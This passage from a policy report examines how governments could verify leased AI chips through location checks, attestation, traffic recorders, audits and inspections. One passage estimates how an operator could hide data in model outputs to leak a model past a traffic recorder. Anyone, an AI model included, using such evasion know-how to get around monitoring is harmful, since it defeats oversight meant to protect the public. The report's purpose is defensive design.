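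*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers, costing less than $1 million over several years, would be enough. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, notes that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. It is accurate enough to distinguish Norway from China, but it could hardly distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one across the strait in Johor, Malaysia, because 25 km adds only about a quarter of a millisecond to the round trip.

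Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest to a working system. Converge Digest reported that Nvidia first presented it as a voluntary tool for keeping chips healthy, and said it contained no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, the company announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips.

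The operator installs a small program on its servers, and the program sends readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that Nvidia judges location from these readings and communication delays. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that the company has not given a start date for the requirement or explained exactly how it will check locations during audits. Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no published penalties for operators that fail to comply.

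The Chip Security Act would make such checks a legal requirement. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Unnamed people told Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that on 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put it in the final version. At that point the final text was unpublished and Congress had not yet passed the bill, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

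Eastland expects the act to make the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. Under the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), periodic on-site audits, certificates from an American company in control of the chips, or timed replies could each have satisfied this requirement. A company that chose audits would give a lease inspector a periodic count of the chips, but no information between audits.

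An amendment that Huizenga (2026) proposed in June begins with a government study of ways to verify whether someone has illegally "diverted or accessed" a chip. Access could include remote use, which is much closer to what a lease register records, but the final text may not keep that wording.

Opponents argue that compulsory location checks would make chips easier to attack. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the weaknesses could spread to the systems the chips power, including those of American allies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill forbids kill switches and backdoors. But the clause it quotes provides only that the bill may not be interpreted as requiring a mechanism such as a kill switch, which is weaker than a ban. The security concern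 seems more serious for software that can control a chip than for software that only reads data from it. But even read-only software needs an outside connection, which some sensitive users will not want.

Like a headcount, a location report leaves open which customer is using the chips.

### What a chip can sign

Attestation goes further because the chip signs a statement about its own condition. According to Nvidia, the Fleet Intelligence program on the server requests measurements of the chip's firmware and settings, which the chip signs with a certificate that traces back to Nvidia. A separate Nvidia service compares the measurements with expected values and returns a pass or a fail. This check runs once a day or whenever the operator requests it.

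A pass is good evidence that the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered, but it does not show which model the customer runs. Fleet Intelligence attests only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so this check is unavailable for many of the chips discussed so far. The tool can monitor H100s, which belong to the older Hopper generation, but cannot attest them.

Signed replies could still help check leases. Suppose an inspector, without warning, sent every customer at a site a different random number at the same moment, and each customer had its rented chips sign its number. If 300 chips signed for the police and none of them also signed for another customer, the police controlled at least 300 chips at that moment. A provider could not lend the same chips to two customers for the test. Fleet Intelligence is open to cloud tenants as well as owners, so the tools for such a test seem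 to exist for newer chips, though no register uses one.

More ambitious versions would let a customer prove what program it ran without showing the program to anyone. Some processors can already isolate a job from the machine's owner and sign a description of the job. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates this as still needing research for use in government oversight. In April 2026 it reported that the GPU versions did not yet work for jobs spread across several chips. That would exclude the largest Llama 3 model, which needs eight H100s. Researchers have also repeatedly broken similar protections on ordinary processors.

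These checks all depend on trusting the chip's maker, which holds the master keys and decides what counts as a pass. A Canadian auditor may accept that, but China's government would probably not accept an American company's certificate as proof. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with building checks into chips.

### Recording what crosses the cable

Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid the need for a device that both sides trust. Their design records what goes in and out of a data centre without showing it to the inspector:

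1. A device sits on every cable between the AI servers and the outside world.
2. It overwrites spare fields in each packet of data and releases packets on a fixed timetable, so that the operator can't hide messages in either.
3. It calculates a hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the inspector. Hashes, as with sealed register entries, commit the operator to the data without revealing it.
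4. A passive splitter, which simply divides the light in a fibre, gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives. The operator can therefore see that nothing but hashes gets out.
5. The operator stores the original data. Later the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure computing centre, which checks it and runs the work again.

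The device overwrites the spare fields with random numbers, and whoever chose those numbers could hide a message in them. To prevent this, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

If a provider secretly served an extra customer, that customer's requests and answers would also have hashes, which the provider would have to explain when challenged. The design aims to stop the results of secret work from leaving the building, not to stop the work itself, and some data could still get out. A check that re-runs a language model has to tolerate tiny differences in the output, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in every token.

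On a cluster of 200,000 chips at full load, the leak is about 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. At the same rate per chip, the 1,024-chip site would need about 15 months to leak that model, but it could leak about 2.2 gigabytes a day, roughly half a million short documents. The recorder would therefore protect a small site well against the theft of a large model, but it would do little to stop a signals unit that only wants its summaries back. These figures are worst cases because they assume the cheat controls every answer the site produces.

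The device does not exist yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers, and they want specialists to attack it before anyone relies on it. Someone would also have to guard the building, because an unrecorded cable or radio link would defeat the arrangement.

### Staff who know

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks. Three use built-in chip features, network recorders and sensors, and the other three rely on whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Each layer is supposed to provide evidence largely independent of the others, so that a cheat who defeats one could still be caught by another. Drawing on 18 expert interviews, they conclude that states could probably get past the technical layers until much more research is done. The human layers need comparatively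 little preparation.

A false lease usually involves an engineer who sets up the servers and somebody who writes the invoices. A ten-minute interview with either could give an inspector more information than a month of power-meter readings. Interviewers can also question them separately and compare their answers. But it is hard to predict how well this will work, because it depends on how many people know about the deception and how loyal they are. In the Unit 8200 case, some Microsoft staff in Israel seem to have known a good deal that headquarters did not.

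In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward people who report illegal chip exports to BIS (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). A police technician in Brazil who knows that a lease entry is false would gain nothing from the bill unless the lease also involved an illegal export. A country with a register would need its own protected channel for reporting false entries, preferably to a body outside the ministry that signed the lease.

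### Sixty audits

A government cannot interview staff and count chips for every lease, so it will have to choose some. If it picks them at random, the chance of finding at least one false entry is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

where *f* is the share of leases that are false and *k* is the number of audits. The formula assumes that there are many leases and that an audit always recognises a false one.

If 5% of leases are false, 60 audits have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, whether the register has 5,000 entries or 50,000. Cankaya and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to recorded traffic, where 3,200 random checks would detect misreporting of 0.1% with 96% confidence, however much data the site handles.

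If a register of 500 leases contains only one false lease, 60 audits have a 60 in 500 chance of finding it, or 12%. To reach 95%, inspectors would have to audit 475 leases. Audits are therefore much more likely to detect widespread cheating than a single hidden deal.

Inspectors also miss some of the false entries they check. If they miss half, the 95% chance falls to about 78% and the 12% chance to 6%. If they miss none, repeating the audit every quarter would raise the chance of finding the single false lease from 12% to about 40% over a year, but only if the lease lasted that long, and a 90-day lease might be audited only once.

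Random audits are therefore a good way to detect and deter routine understatement of chip counts by providers. To find one police force that is hiding something, officials need a reason to look in a particular place, such as 17,280 unexplained hours, a mismatch between two reports or a call from a technician. If clues narrowed the 500 leases to 50 that included the false one, auditing those 50 would find it with fewer visits than the random sample. Some audits should still be random, because a buyer who knows what looks suspicious can avoid it.

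### Sites that nobody declared

None of these checks covers a site that has not been declared. Auditors draw their sample from a list of sites, so they can't select one that isn't on it. Nobody installs a meter or a network recorder in a building they don't know about, and an account of chip time at one site can balance while the police use 300 chips at another. An undeclared lease at a declared site is easier to detect, because its hours should appear as a gap in that site's account.

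Cankaya and colleagues' design does not cover hidden sites. Baker and colleagues would look for them mainly through intelligence work and whistleblowers, with satellite images as a supplement. Chip sales records can also help. If a manufacturer sold 2,000 chips to a company whose only known site contains 1,024, somebody should ask about the other 976. A sales record or an employee who talks is more likely than a satellite image to reveal a room with 256 chips.

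### A military unit's lease

Inspecting a signals unit is awkward because the details that would reassure an inspector are often the ones an enemy would want. There seems to be no published procedure for checking a military unit's leased chips, so what follows is pieced together from the methods above and from arms control.

An inspector-general who already receives the unit's records is the natural choice to check them. If the chips are in a commercial data centre, the provider's staff can help with some of the checks, because they can inspect the servers without seeing what is on them. If the chips are on a base, only cleared inspectors can enter, and there are no independent records from a provider.

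Without learning anything about the unit's work, the inspector could confirm that:

- the contract matches the entry filed under the unit's number in the register
- the room contains 32 servers with 256 chips, and their serial numbers match the purchase records
- the unit's chips, and no others, respond to a test under the unit's account
- the total hours for the month fit the size of the lease

The inspector-general could then report to parliament that the entry was accurate, without naming the unit or the site.

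Finer measurements would reveal more. Readings taken every second can show whether a chip is training a model or doing something else, and a jump in activity one night might reveal an operation. Monthly totals are much safer. Fleet Intelligence could be a problem because, if a French unit rented chips from a neocloud that ran the program, readings from those chips would go to an American company's cloud service. Nvidia says the readings cover only the machine, but an intelligence service might reasonably object even to that. Hospitals have less to fear because the readings contain no patient records.

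None of these steps would confirm that the unit is transcribing foreign radio traffic rather than its own citizens' phone calls. A cleared inspector would have to look at the work. The inspector could choose 20 jobs at random from the unit's logs, read their inputs and outputs, and compare them with the unit's legal mandate. By the formula above, the inspector would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one improper job if one in ten was improper, but only about an 18% chance if one in a hundred was. The inspector would also need some assurance that the logs were complete. The chip-time account would help, because deleted jobs would leave hours unexplained.

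A foreign government could check less. No treaty gives the supplier's government a right to count a French signals unit's chips, so it would have to rely on what the provider told it, or on a statement from the French inspector-general. States have let foreign inspectors into military sites, under restrictions, because they had signed arms-control treaties that gave them the same right in return. Under New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, the inspected side could cover its warheads while inspectors counted them. Foreign inspectors could similarly count covered servers, and the host could switch off the screens before they came in.
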